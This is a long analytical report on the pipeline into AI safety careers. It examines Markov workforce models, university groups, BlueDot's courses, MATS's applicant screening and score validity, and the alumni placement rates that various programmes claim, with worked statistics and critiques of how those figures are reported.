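Markov models still need limits on the number of places. If a second class of 1,000 takes the course a year after the first, then by the table 32 people would be in fellowships the following year, but there are only 20 places. *A Discrete-Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues, 2026) handles this by setting faculty hiring in American mathematics to the number of vacancies or the number of candidates, whichever is smaller. When universities in the model award more degrees,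 the extra graduates pile up in temporary research posts and the number of faculty does not rise. The equations partly guarantee this result, because vacancies arise only when faculty leave, at 3% a year, so hiring can at most replace them. The model shows how a queue forms when a field has stopped growing. AI safety has been adding jobs quickly, so a queue would form there only if people finished fellowships faster than employers created posts.

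A standard Markov model also has no memory. In the table above, someone on a third fellowship has the same 75% chance of a job as someone on a first, and a person who left last month is as likely to return as one who left ten years ago. *Workforce Populations* (Bryce and Henderson, 2020) measured how much this matters by simulating a sudden rise in recruitment to the Canadian Armed Forces. At its worst, the memoryless forecast was wrong by about 3% of the planned growth for part-time reserves and 12% for full-time regular forces. It got the timing wrong but the eventual size right, because that size depends only on recruitment and average length of service. Forecasting is harder in AI safety, because the field is nowhere near a settled size and the number of people is small. With 20 fellows and a true job rate of 75%, chance alone would often produce 13 or 17 jobs instead of 15.

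With good data, these models can compare changes at different stages. Srinivasa and colleagues used records of British medical students and trainees to build one that includes breaks in training, skipped levels, arrivals from abroad and doctors who return after retiring. Its projection from 2019 figures was within 4% of the actual number of consultant physicians in 2023. On a high forecast of demand, it predicts a shortage of 11,000 full-time equivalents by 2048. Raising medical school intake from 10,000 to 17,000 a year would reduce the shortage to 9,000. The effect wouldn't be visible until after 2035, because new students take almost 17 years on average to become consultants. Cutting the share who leave at each of two later points in training from about 15% to 5% would reduce the shortage to 7,500 and start to help after five years. Doing both would reduce it to about 5,000.

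These results show how much sooner a change near the end of a long route takes effect than an earlier one. They do not show that late stages always matter more, since the two changes differ in size and probably in cost. Both changes also depend on more training posts.

AI safety has no comparable records, but collecting some could take fairly little work. *Automatically assembling a full census of an academic field* (Morgan, Way and Clauset, 2018) describes a program that gathered the names and titles of computer science faculty from the websites of 205 North American departments within hours. Comparing this list with an earlier one, which had taken about 1,600 hours to compile by hand, showed how many people had stayed and how many had left over six years. Staff lists from AI safety organisations at two different dates would give the same information for the "in a job" row of the table.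 The other rows would need records from courses and fellowships, like those that Talent Commons is meant to combine.

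## How well do university groups and introductory courses work as entry points?

Many people take their first organised step into AI safety through a student group or an online course. The two overlap because most groups teach their own short course, often using BlueDot Impact's reading list. By early 2024, BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups worldwide were using its curricula.

### What groups and courses do each week

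*AI safety university organizing* gathers the opinions of organisers from 13 student groups, when about 70 existed. The groups usually start the term by emailing university mailing lists to invite students to apply for an introductory course. This course, which groups tend to call a fellowship, is a discussion class that runs for about seven weeks. The organisers voted nine to two for doing the reading during the session, because many students don't do it at home. A new group in Buenos Aires chose instead to split each class, so that students who have prepared discuss open questions while the rest get a short summary. Many groups also serve dinner, and every organiser in the poll wanted social events at least every fortnight.

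Groups differ more in what they offer after the course. Some run reading groups for members who have finished it. Research projects have had mixed success at best, partly because few groups have anyone qualified to supervise them. Organisers therefore generally send members to outside programmes such as SPAR and MATS. Georgia Tech's group started a study group using materials from ARENA, a machine learning bootcamp for people entering AI safety. According to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, eight people joined in the first few months, and most planned to become full-time safety researchers after graduating.

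BlueDot Impact's main introductory course is now *AGI Strategy*, which is free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. For each of its five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours on a video call with about eight others and a facilitator. They study what drives AI progress, how AI could cause great harm and what people might do about it. In the last unit, participants choose a focus, make a plan and look at further courses and programmes.

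BlueDot Impact publishes one facilitator's advice to new facilitators, which includes writing out answers to the exercises beforehand, reminding participants about the reading two days ahead, and asking anyone who arrives unprepared to join a later session. After the course, BlueDot suggests promising graduates to recruiters at partner organisations and offers some people grants to leave their jobs and move into AI safety.

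Many participants in BlueDot's alignment course had been in contact with the field before they applied, so the course was already their second or third step. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reviewed one round and found that about 60% of the people accepted had come on someone's recommendation. The effective altruism community accounted for 20% of the intake and 80,000 Hours for another 15%.

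### The growth of Pathfinder

Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, for students who run groups, gives each new group $500 to start, then money for meals, rooms and other expenses under a budget that the organisers draw up with a mentor, an experienced organiser who talks with them regularly. Before Pathfinder, Kairos ran a programme in which mentors spent the first three weeks helping organisers choose a strategy and plan the term, and most pairs continued until the end of term.

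According to Kairos, Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to 65 at 51 universities in 11 countries by autumn 2025, and to more than 100 now. Some of this growth probably reflects a change of funder, since Pathfinder took over an existing grant scheme for student organisers. The figures do not show how many students the groups reach.

Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. With money from Kairos, they are looking for students who could start groups at the others. They think suitable students exist at these universities but do not know that help is available, or are put off by the work and by having to become "the AI safety person" on campus. When the Harvard and MIT groups expanded in 2022, several organisers spent nearly all their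 time on them, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, so a budget for only food and room hire would greatly understate what a group needs.

### What becomes of group members

Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. This is good evidence that many people in the field were involved in a university group. But the survey did not cover former members who went into other work, so it does not show what share of group members enter the field.

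Individual groups have published a few numbers. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members obtained paid fellowships or full-time roles that year. The group accepted over 150 people onto its introductory courses in the same year and had 50 to 100 active members, so the rate is about 10% of people on the courses, or roughly 15% to 30% of active members. Neither rate tracks a single cohort, since some of the 15 may have taken the course in an earlier year. The count also includes paid fellowships, which are a stage on the way to a job, and the organisers call the year an outlier.

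The group at the University of British Columbia had a more disappointing experience. One of its founders had hoped that, because students think so little about their careers, strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many of them. The group asked participants in its technical course, after the first and last sessions, whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks. UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that the answers counted against the founder's hypothesis. Students who lose interest often miss the last session, which should make the final answers overstate interest, so a flaw in the survey is unlikely to explain the result. Several members later applied for jobs and training programmes, and the organisers believe the group influenced at least some of them.

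Kairos has counted about 80 people who took part in one of its programmes and now work full time at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for former participants in such jobs, and staff then checked each case by hand. The total covers all of Kairos's programmes, including SPAR, which is much larger than Pathfinder. It also provides little evidence about ordinary group members, because Pathfinder's participants are the groups' organisers.

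### The 2022 alignment course

The most detailed evidence about an introductory course comes from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact*, which follows up all 342 people who were offered a place in one round, from 450 applications. Judging from the applications, 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024, staff checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and other online writing, and sent a survey. They found 123 people working on AI safety more or less full time, which is 36% of the 342, though the published figure is 37%.

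Some of the 342 may never have attended. BlueDot kept no reliable attendance records in 2022, so nobody can calculate the rate for people who finished. In the 2024 round that Jones reviewed, 17% dropped out. If the same share had dropped out in 2022 and none of them had entered the field, the rate among the remaining 284 people would be 43%.

If all of the original 18 stayed in the field, 105 of the 123 workers are new. Of these, 85 wrote in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had some idea of how to do it. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot believes most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion counts all of them.

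The course cost roughly £440 a student, or £150,480 for 342 students. That is £1,433 per added worker if the course added 105 workers, or £7,524 if it added 20.

The second figure is over five times the first because it leaves out the 85 people who already hoped to enter the field. The lower cost is right only if none of them would have entered without the course, while the higher cost assumes the course made no difference to any of them. Both assumptions are extreme. If a fifth of the 85 would not have entered otherwise, the course added 37 people at about £4,070 each. It may also have helped others start sooner, as some reported in the survey. If all 85 had started three months sooner, they would have done about 21 extra years of work in total, but BlueDot does not estimate how much time anyone saved.

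The count of 20 could also be too high. It is based largely on what people wrote in their applications, and someone with no plans in January 2022 could easily have made some after ChatGPT came out that November. These 20 people were also interested enough in AI alignment to apply for a course on it. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants who received no offer, as it did the 342. If many of the 108 had also entered the field, the course would deserve less credit. The comparison would be imperfect, since BlueDot presumably rejected weaker candidates, but it would take little work.

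The total of 105 would be roughly a quarter of McAleese's estimate of the field's growth over two years. Either this one round was a remarkably common route into the field, or BlueDot counted people who aren't on McAleese's lists.

Later programmes probably spent money on many of the same people, so a funder who added up every programme's results would count some workers twice.

### BlueDot's current claim

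BlueDot Impact now states on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". The page does not define an impactful role or give the number of graduates the percentage is based on. Thomas-Walters (2026) looked for a definition and a method while auditing 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* and found neither.

This makes the figure impossible to compare with the 36% from 2022. The 2022 rate covers everyone who received an offer, counts roughly full-time AI safety work, and allows about two years for people to find it. The current rate covers graduates and allows six months, which is short for a career change. The 25% could therefore reflect faster entry than in 2022, but it could equally reflect a looser definition of which jobs count. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, and a job in that field would presumably count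 as impactful without adding anyone to AI safety.

If 25% of BlueDot's more than 10,000 alumni had found such roles, that would be about 2,500 people, far more than the nearly 1,000 whom 80,000 Hours counted in AI safety jobs. The 25% may apply only to recent classes, or only to graduates who answered a survey. BlueDot also encourages people to take an introductory course and then specialise, so the same person might be counted more than once.

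BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports $12.6 million in grants so far, some of which pay people to leave their jobs and move into the field. The 25% placement rate may include graduates living on such grants, in which case BlueDot is funding some of the placements it counts.

BlueDot has also become more selective. In 2022 it made offers to 76% of applicants. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* says that the organization now rejects more than half of applicants to its introductory course and looks for people who are "already taking action", such as by applying for jobs or attending events. These people are more likely to find work in the field within six months whether or not the course teaches them anything. Stricter selection can therefore raise the placement rate without increasing the number of people who enter the field because of the course, and may even reduce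 that number.

Employers seem to value the courses. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* draws on answers from 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI, who recommended BlueDot's courses more often than any other step for gaining skills. This may be partly because the courses suit more people than a selective fellowship does.

### Do application scores predict who gets involved?

Groups and courses that select their students need a way to predict who will benefit. Yale's effective altruism group used to interview applicants for its introductory fellowship and score them from 1 to 5 on six criteria. After noticing that a few people who had barely got in became very active, the organisers compared the scores with what fellows did later. They ranked the fellows in each class by engagement, with those who became president of the group at the top, those who regularly attended events lower,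 and those who dropped out last.

They then calculated how well the two rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 means unrelated and −1 means reversed. The results for four classes in 2019 and 2020 were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, so the interviews apparently didn't help them predict who would get involved.

But each class had at most 17 people, and in a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For the class with a correlation of 0.10, the data were consistent with anything from −0.37 to 0.69. Interviews could therefore still be quite useful despite these results.

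The organisers could also compare only the people they had admitted. If the interviews screened out the least suitable applicants, the scores could have helped with selection and still predicted little among those admitted. One reader pointed out that height hardly predicts which professional basketball players earn most, but teams are not wrong to choose tall players. This problem matters less for the two spring classes, when Yale admitted most of the people it interviewed, and the scores predicted no better for those classes.

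Engagement with a student group is also very different from a career in AI safety, and a fellow who stopped attending to do research would have ranked low. The organisers had spent a lot of time on interviews without finding any sign that the scores worked, so they decided to admit everyone who met a basic standard and to offer later places when a class was full.

Jones found much the same thing with BlueDot's scores. Among people on the 2024 course, 14% of those with the highest application rating submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the rest, and 28% had near-perfect attendance, compared with 30% of the rest. The ratings matched facilitators' judgments somewhat better. Facilitators singled out 11% of the top-rated participants as especially promising and 5% of the others. Jones suspected that some of the best applicants had demanding jobs and little time for the course.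 Jones also looked up a few rejected applicants and found some who had since entered the field or were seriously trying to, and who probably should have been accepted.

Jones also offers weak evidence that the ratings had some predictive power. Applicants with a neutral rating made up 25% of the course but 20% of its "strong participants". However, everyone with the highest rating automatically counted as a strong participant, so neutral applicants would have been underrepresented even if the ratings predicted nothing.

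How people heard about the course was sometimes more informative. Participants who came through LinkedIn advertisements dropped out at a rate of 33%, about twice the average, and none submitted a high-quality project or earned a facilitator's recommendation. The group was small, and early results from the next round suggested that better advertising had helped greatly. Still, this is a case where the marginal rate fell below the average.

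Student organisers mostly favour selection despite such results. In the poll of AI safety groups, respondents supported accepting fewer than half of applicants to an introductory course by nine to two. They hoped this would improve discussions, a reasonable aim but different from predicting careers. They also liked applications that take at least 15 minutes, since people who don't complete one may not attend either. In the discussion of Yale's results, one reader warned that choosing only the keenest applicants can leave a programme with people who would have got involved anyway.

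### Courses that also aim to inform

The drop-off in the 2022 study was 219 people, and BlueDot did not report how they used what they had learned. Some of them may still count as successes, since a course can be worthwhile without leading to a change of job. Jones mentions a participant in national security who did an interesting project at work as part of the 2024 course but could not share it. A physics professor joined the Buenos Aires group to learn about bias in her research and discovered a much larger subject.

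Some groups aim mainly to inform students. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* describes a semester of lectures, workshops and site visits at George Washington University. The group's founder believes that dozens of students learned about AI policy and that several became substantially more likely to pursue a career in it. If 50 students attended and three later took AI policy jobs, the conversion rate would be 6%, but that figure would not measure how much the students learned, which was the group's main aim.

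A low conversion rate could therefore result from either a good course or a bad one. To tell them apart, organisers could test what participants understand before and after the course, and ask a year later whether they have used any of it. For instance, a civil servant might have drafted a rule differently, or a software engineer might have raised a concern at work. The British Columbia group measured career intentions, which would not capture these effects.

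The two aims also favour different students. A senior official who is happy in government is a poor choice for a course meant to fill jobs, but may be the best applicant for one meant to inform people. A funder who ranked courses by placement rate would encourage them to turn such officials away. BlueDot has moved towards placement. In early 2024 it described its goal as equipping decision-makers to handle powerful technologies. It now describes itself as building a workforce and asks applicants whether they will act on the course within six months. A low placement rate would be a more serious criticism of its courses now than in early 2024.

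The cost per extra worker also depends on how much of the teaching's value lay in informing people. The £150,480 paid for teaching all 342 people, including the 219 who were not working in AI safety two years later. If that share was a third, only about £100,000 should count towards recruitment, and each of the 20 extra workers would have cost about £5,000 instead of £7,524.

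## How many applicants do the selective programmes turn away, and do they pick well?

People who finish an introductory course often apply next for a research fellowship, and most of them don't get in. MATS (2026) is an unusually detailed record of how one fellowship chooses, covering five rounds of applications in 31 short analyses. The analyses have no named author and are on a website separate from MATS's own, but they draw on its internal records. They also contain references to instruction files and saved memories like those AI coding tools keep, so such a tool probably did much of the work.

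The text of these analyses sometimes contradicts the tables. For example, according to the text, mentors ranked about 30% of the people who reached mentor review, but the counts give 24%. The counts are safer to rely on, and the overall rate they give, 5.7%, fits the 4–7% that MATS quotes in its advice to applicants.

### One round of MATS

These are the counts for summer 2026, when MATS first reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving the work to its mentors:

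| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of applicants | What made the cut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% | A language model |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 40.4% | 36.5% | Mostly scores based on a language model's grades |
| Engaged by a mentor's stream | 519 | 64.6% | 23.6% | Mentors' choice of whom to test or interview |
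| Ranked by a stream | 189 | 36.4% | 8.6% | Mentors' judgement after tests and interviews |
| Offered a place | 126 | 66.7% | 5.7% | Rankings and the number of places |

The cut before mentor review removed 1,187 people, more than all the other cuts combined. For applicants to the empirical track, which covers experimental research and was by far the most popular, MATS turned the language model's grades into a single score:

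score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied each applicant's research grade by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely their experience matched the research they wanted to do. A physicist with the top research grade of 4, but in a distant field, and 3s for everything else would score 2.7, while someone with 3s in everything and directly relevant experience would score 3.0. The formula can therefore favour people who have already done similar work over stronger researchers from other fields.

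Applicants who got past this cut chose which streams to apply to. Each stream is a mentor or group of mentors with a research topic. Some applicants later dropped out by choice. Megastream, a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, sent a five-hour test to perhaps as many as 112 people, and about 87 finished it. At the end, 63 people whom mentors had ranked went on a waiting list.

About two thirds of the people who missed out did so before any stream had considered them. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* allows a rough estimate of how many good candidates were among them, because some low scorers on the empirical track still reached the mentors. They may have done so through another track they had also chosen, or because staff made an exception. Of the people who got that far, mentors ranked 29% of those in the top fifth by score, 15% of those in the next fifth,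 and 10%, 9% and 5% of those in the three below.

If mentors had ranked everyone else at the same rates, they would have picked about 80 more people in addition to the 147 they ranked. That estimate is probably too high, because staff may have seen promise in the low scorers they let through, and busy mentors might have ranked no more people in total. Mentors would also have had to consider about 890 more applicants, or 11 for each extra person ranked, compared with about five in the actual round. The cut saved mentors a lot of time, but it probably excluded dozens of people they would have liked.

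*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that outreach that attracts many weak candidates does little harm, because programmes such as MATS can still enforce high standards. But as applications grow, programmes can do this only by relying more on quick screening, which also rejects some strong candidates.

### Comparing acceptance rates

MATS's acceptance rate has fallen mainly because more people apply. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,296 completed applications in the round before summer 2026. At least 117 of those applicants (9%) received offers. In the summer 2026 round, applications rose by 70% and offers by at most 8%. Someone who would have narrowly earned an offer in the earlier round could easily have been rejected in the later one.

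Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes MATS as nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Żurek found fellowships that are even harder to get into, with acceptance rates below 3%, while BlueDot's 2022 course accepted most of its applicants. These differences are weak evidence about the quality of the people admitted. A fellowship with a ten-minute form will attract more casual applicants than one that asks for a long essay, so its acceptance rate will be lower even if it admits the same people.

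A person's chance of getting into at least one programme also depends on how much the programmes' selections overlap. Someone who applies to five fellowships, each with a 5% acceptance rate, has a 23% chance of at least one offer if the decisions are unrelated, but only a 5% chance if all five select the same people.

Mentors within MATS often want different people. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* lists 80 applicants whom Megastream rejected after its test. Other streams ranked 29% of them, slightly more than the 24% for everyone at mentor review. Being chosen for Megastream's test should have been a good sign for their chances elsewhere, but failing it did not rule them out. The streams also look for different strengths. Those working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, put most weight on mathematics and research skills. Streams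 on control and oversight, which try to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are untrustworthy, favoured software engineering and soft skills.

### Do application scores predict performance?

Agreement between a score and the mentors' rankings shows only that two sets of selectors like the same people. To find out whether they pick well, a programme has to look at what its fellows do after they are selected. MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows on knowledge of the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. The summer fellows had no ratings yet when MATS produced the analyses in May 2026, so the evidence comes from the previous three rounds.

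In those rounds, applicants took a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* measures how well the test predicted admission, using the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A useless test would give 0.5. The three rounds gave 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, so people with high scores were clearly more likely to get in.

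Test scores did not predict mentors' overall ratings of the fellows. The correlations in the three rounds were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Each round had only 57 to 71 fellows with both a score and a rating, too few to draw a firm conclusion from any one round. With the three rounds pooled, the true correlation among the fellows is probably not much above 0.05.

MATS's analysis presents this as strong evidence for dropping the test, but it is weaker than it looks because mentors rated only the people who got in, the same problem as with Yale's interviews. Those people tend to have similar test scores, which leaves less variation to compare with their later performance (range restriction).

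A standard formula shows how large the effect can be. Let r be the correlation between test scores and performance among all applicants, and let u be the spread of scores among those admitted, divided by the spread among all applicants. If the programme selects on the test alone, the correlation among those admitted is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the true correlation across all applicants is 0.4, which would make the test quite useful, and the programme admits the top 6% of scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation among fellows is about 0.38 times that among all applicants, and the correlation among fellows drops to about 0.16. A sample of 60 fellows is too small to distinguish that reliably from zero.

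MATS looked at much more than the coding test, so its fellows' scores probably varied more than in this example. But when a programme uses several criteria, someone who gets in despite a poor coding score usually has another strength, such as a good publication record, and mentors may rate them highly for it. That can push the correlation among fellows to zero or below, even if the test would help to predict performance across the whole applicant pool.

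The summer 2026 score shows the same effect of selection. The chance that an applicant ranked by a stream outscored one whom no stream ranked was 0.82 across all empirical applicants, but 0.68 among those who reached mentor review. The 0.82 is also partly circular, because mentors could not rank people whom the score had already eliminated.

Combining the coding test with other information worked somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* adds education, relevant background and, in the two later rounds, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together with the test, these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings, although the text gives the figure as less than 25% for every round. These percentages overstate how well the applications predict ratings, because the groups were small. With 55 to 67 fellows and seven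 to nine pieces of information about each, random numbers would explain somewhere between 11% and 17% of the variation. Range restriction has the opposite effect, so the same information might explain more if MATS could rate every applicant.

Megastream's test was designed independently of MATS's scoring, so it provides a check on that scoring that does not depend on mentors' opinions. Among the 87 people who finished the test, the correlation between MATS scores and test results was 0.05, and the data were consistent with correlations from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed both MATS's and Megastream's cuts, so this comparison, too, covers only people chosen for similar strengths.

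Medicine has had the same difficulty. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, compared applications with later assessments at five American emergency medicine training programmes and found that the usual selection factors did not correlate with new doctors' performance. This study, too, could include only doctors the programmes had trained.

Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of how good fellows are. A fellow rated highly on one of the four qualities tends to be rated highly on all of them, which suggests that mentors base every rating on a general impression. Average ratings stayed at around 7 out of 10 from round to round, even after MATS began to review some applications centrally. MATS concludes that the quality of fellows depends more on who applies than on how the programme chooses. Alternatively, mentors may give a typical fellow a 7 however good that year's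 fellows are.

So MATS has reasonable grounds for using its score to reject the weakest applicants, but little evidence that the score ranks the strong ones correctly. It could learn more by choosing at random among applicants near the cut-off and admitting a few with lower scores than usual. Their ratings would show whether differences in score predict differences in performance.

### What a rejection tells the applicant

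Applicants have even less information than the programmes, because rejections rarely come with a reason. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) describes people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or another programme rejected them, and others who were too scared to apply for any research post after one bad conversation with a senior researcher. LawrenceC, who had moved between several safety organisations despite various setbacks, thought most newcomers took such signals too seriously. People improve, and someone who does badly in one role may do well in a similar one.

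One reader did three internships in different areas of AI safety, with mediocre results in each, before finding a kind of research that suited them. Another, who ran a shared office for people in the field, told rejected applicants that a brief application process was not enough to judge their work with confidence.

These accounts come mostly from people who eventually succeeded. Someone who applied for three years and then left is unlikely to join the discussion. The accounts show that capable people get rejected, but they don't show what share of rejected people are capable or how long anyone should keep trying. LawrenceC also warned that some readers needed the opposite advice, particularly those who were already pushing themselves too hard or had useful work they enjoyed.

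A commenter argued in late 2024 that the problem had got worse because more people wanted to enter the field while experienced researchers were spending more time on their own projects. As a result, the commenter said, newcomers increasingly had to get past simple rules and systems. MATS's use of a language model to grade applications is a later example.

### Applying again

According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 567 of the summer 2026 applicants, about a quarter of the pool, had applied in an earlier round. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up 46% of the people ranked.

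On the empirical track, returning applicants were 1.6 times as likely to reach mentor review and, once there, 1.8 times as likely to end up on a mentor's list. These figures come from the analysis's own table, but its text attributes most of the gap to the early screening and plays down any difference at mentor review.

A typical rejected applicant would not necessarily double their chances by waiting six months. People who came close the first time are probably more likely to try again, and they would have done better than average anyway. Others may have gained skills, learned how to fill in the form or got to know people in the field. Those contacts could help considerably, since references from AI safety organisations helped applicants more than any other kind. MATS did not record how far returning applicants had got before, so nobody can separate these explanations.

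Most rejected applicants did not apply again that summer. The four previous rounds brought in about 4,800 completed applications. Even if people had applied twice on average, that would be 2,400 people. A few hundred of them got in, so far more were rejected than the 567 who returned. Presumably some of the rest found another fellowship or a job, and others lost interest.

Continuing to apply takes a lot of work. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes several months of mostly unsuccessful applications, which required reading many mentors' pages. Garg turned this reading into a study of the projects offered by MATS, SPAR and two other programmes. MATS advises applicants to produce public work of this kind, but few people can afford to do it unpaid for long.

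### Passing on the near-misses

MATS's advice page directs applicants to other programmes, funders and free career advice. Everyone gets the same list, whether a language model rejected them in the first screen or three mentors wanted them but had no places left. MATS could make more useful referrals by starting with the 63 people on the waiting list, then moving to the 330 whom a stream engaged but did not rank. At least one stream ranked each person on the waiting list, and MATS knows what kind of research they applied to do. The waiting list would also make a good comparison group for measuring the effect of the fellowship.

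Some programmes already share applicants. Anthropic considered some of the summer's MATS applicants for its own fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program. Kairos's shared directory, Talent Commons, would extend this to many programmes.

How much a referral helps depends on whether the next programme has room and wants similar people. A place on the waiting list for an interpretability stream may mean little to a group that needs software engineers. Employers who already have hundreds of applicants may not need more names. Referrals seem more likely to help at the fellowships Żurek found with spare places, provided those fellowships would accept people whom MATS liked but could not take.

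Sharing low scores also carries a risk. At present, an applicant whom one programme misjudges is assessed afresh by the next. If five fellowships all relied on the same score, they would misjudge the same people, and the 23% chance in the earlier example would fall towards 5%. Programmes could avoid most of this risk by leaving out scores and sharing only favourable information, such as that a mentor had ranked someone.

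## How many people who finish a training programme go on to work in AI safety?

Training programmes report placement rates from about a third to 90%. LASR Labs, a London research programme with classes of 12 to 16 people, reports the highest rate, saying in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a fellowship in European AI policy, puts its rate at 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Neither organisation has published an impact report. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups.

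Some programmes have published more than a headline figure. MATS has surveyed its alumni at least twice and followed up one group separately. AI Safety Camp, in which teams of newcomers spend several weeks on a research project with a mentor, commissioned an outside study, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. The table lists their results alongside BlueDot Impact's follow-up of its 2022 course and Kairos's count of former participants in safety jobs.

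| Programme and source | Starting group | Response rate | Time since programme | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | About 157 alumni, 2021–2023 | 46% | About 6 months to over 2 years | Alignment job, internship or independent research | 78% |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 36 fellows | – | About 5 months | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% |
| MATS, 2025 survey | 106 respondents, 2023–2025 | – | Up to 2 years | Work at an AI safety organisation | 50–80% or more |
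| MATS, 2026 advertisement | 446 fellows | – | Up to 4 years | Direct work in AI safety or security | About 80% |
| LASR Labs, recruitment posts | All alumni | – | – | Work in AI safety or security | 90% |
| Talos, donation appeal | 83 alumni | – | – | Talos's own count | 70% |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | 342 people offered places | Staff looked up everyone | About 2 years | Roughly full-time AI safety work | 36% |
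| Arb Research, AI Safety Camp survey | 249 participants | 10% | Varies | AI safety work or a side project | 71% |
| Arb Research, AI Safety Camp publications | 101 participants | Researchers looked up everyone | Varies | A publication on AI or AI safety | 48% |
| Kairos, search for alumni | – | Staff checked public information | Up to 2 years | Full-time job at a core safety organisation | About 80 people |

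### What MATS's alumni were doing

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 answered. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in control or in alignment, the research area that tries to give AI systems the right goals. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS combined the two groups to get 78%.

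The alumni's descriptions of their work show how broad these categories are. One alumnus was a first-year graduate student at Oxford continuing research begun at MATS, and another was a doctoral student at Imperial College London trying to turn a MATS idea into a thesis project. A third had finished an introductory fellowship after MATS and was working on an AI Safety Camp project, though people usually do these programmes before a selective research fellowship.

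Some of the independent researchers were probably looking for jobs. Just over half of all respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first interview. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, which would be about 25 of the 72 respondents if everyone who got past the first interview had answered. Many alumni wanted more help, and 39% said job recommendations would be useful. One had been applying for AI safety positions "for years" and found it too stressful to live on short-term grants.

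MATS later followed up with people who had stayed on for a four-month extension in spring 2024. About five months after the extension ended, 61% were working full time on AI safety, which matches the sum of the 33% doing independent research, the 22% studying for a PhD and the 6% working at technical safety organisations. Another 17% had no job. If the percentages cover all 36 fellows, the 6% is two people. Counting PhD students along with those at safety organisations raises the figure to 28%.

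Five months is a short time to find a job, and research fellows may prefer to finish a paper first. But the difference between 6% and 61% comes entirely from the definition used, since both figures describe the same people on the same date.

The MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 is harder to use. The published analysis covers 106 of the 123 responses. Its table gives the share of each class that worked at an AI safety organisation as between 83% and 100%, and the share that worked at a leading AI company as between 50% and 100%. That is about 101 people at safety organisations and 86 at the companies, so at least 81 of the 106 would have to be in both groups. Counting company safety teams as safety organisations could produce some overlap, but hardly that much. The accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more.

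Timing makes the table's job figures even less plausible. MATS's eighth programme ran in summer 2025, so the 33 respondents whose latest class was that programme or its extension had only just finished or were still fellows. Yet the table lists all 18 people from the extension as working at leading AI companies.

The publication figures look more reasonable. About 36% of those 33 people had published something since joining MATS, compared with 77% of people from earlier classes, as one would expect if research takes time to appear. MATS also warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer.

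### How non-response changes a rate

The share of all alumni who work in the field depends partly on people who did not answer the survey:

share of all alumni = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here r is the response rate, a is the share of respondents in the field, and b is the share of non-respondents in the field. For the 2024 MATS survey, r is 0.46 and a is 0.78, so the formula becomes 0.36 + 0.54b. The true rate would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were in the field and 90% if all of them were.

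Both extremes are unlikely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the rate for all alumni would be 57%. It would be 78% only if the two groups were equally likely to be in the field. Counting only jobs and internships, the possible range is 23% to 77%.

A correction to the MATS report gives a small clue about the alumni who didn't respond. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents, or five people, worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. Two of the five belonged to a later class, and another two had answered in September 2024, after MATS had closed the data used for its statistics. That left one person, or 1.4%. Researchers sometimes treat late respondents as a rough guide to people who never answer, and here the late responses included two capabilities workers, compared with one among the 72 earlier responses. But several other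 alumni also answered late, so these two people can't be used to estimate a rate.

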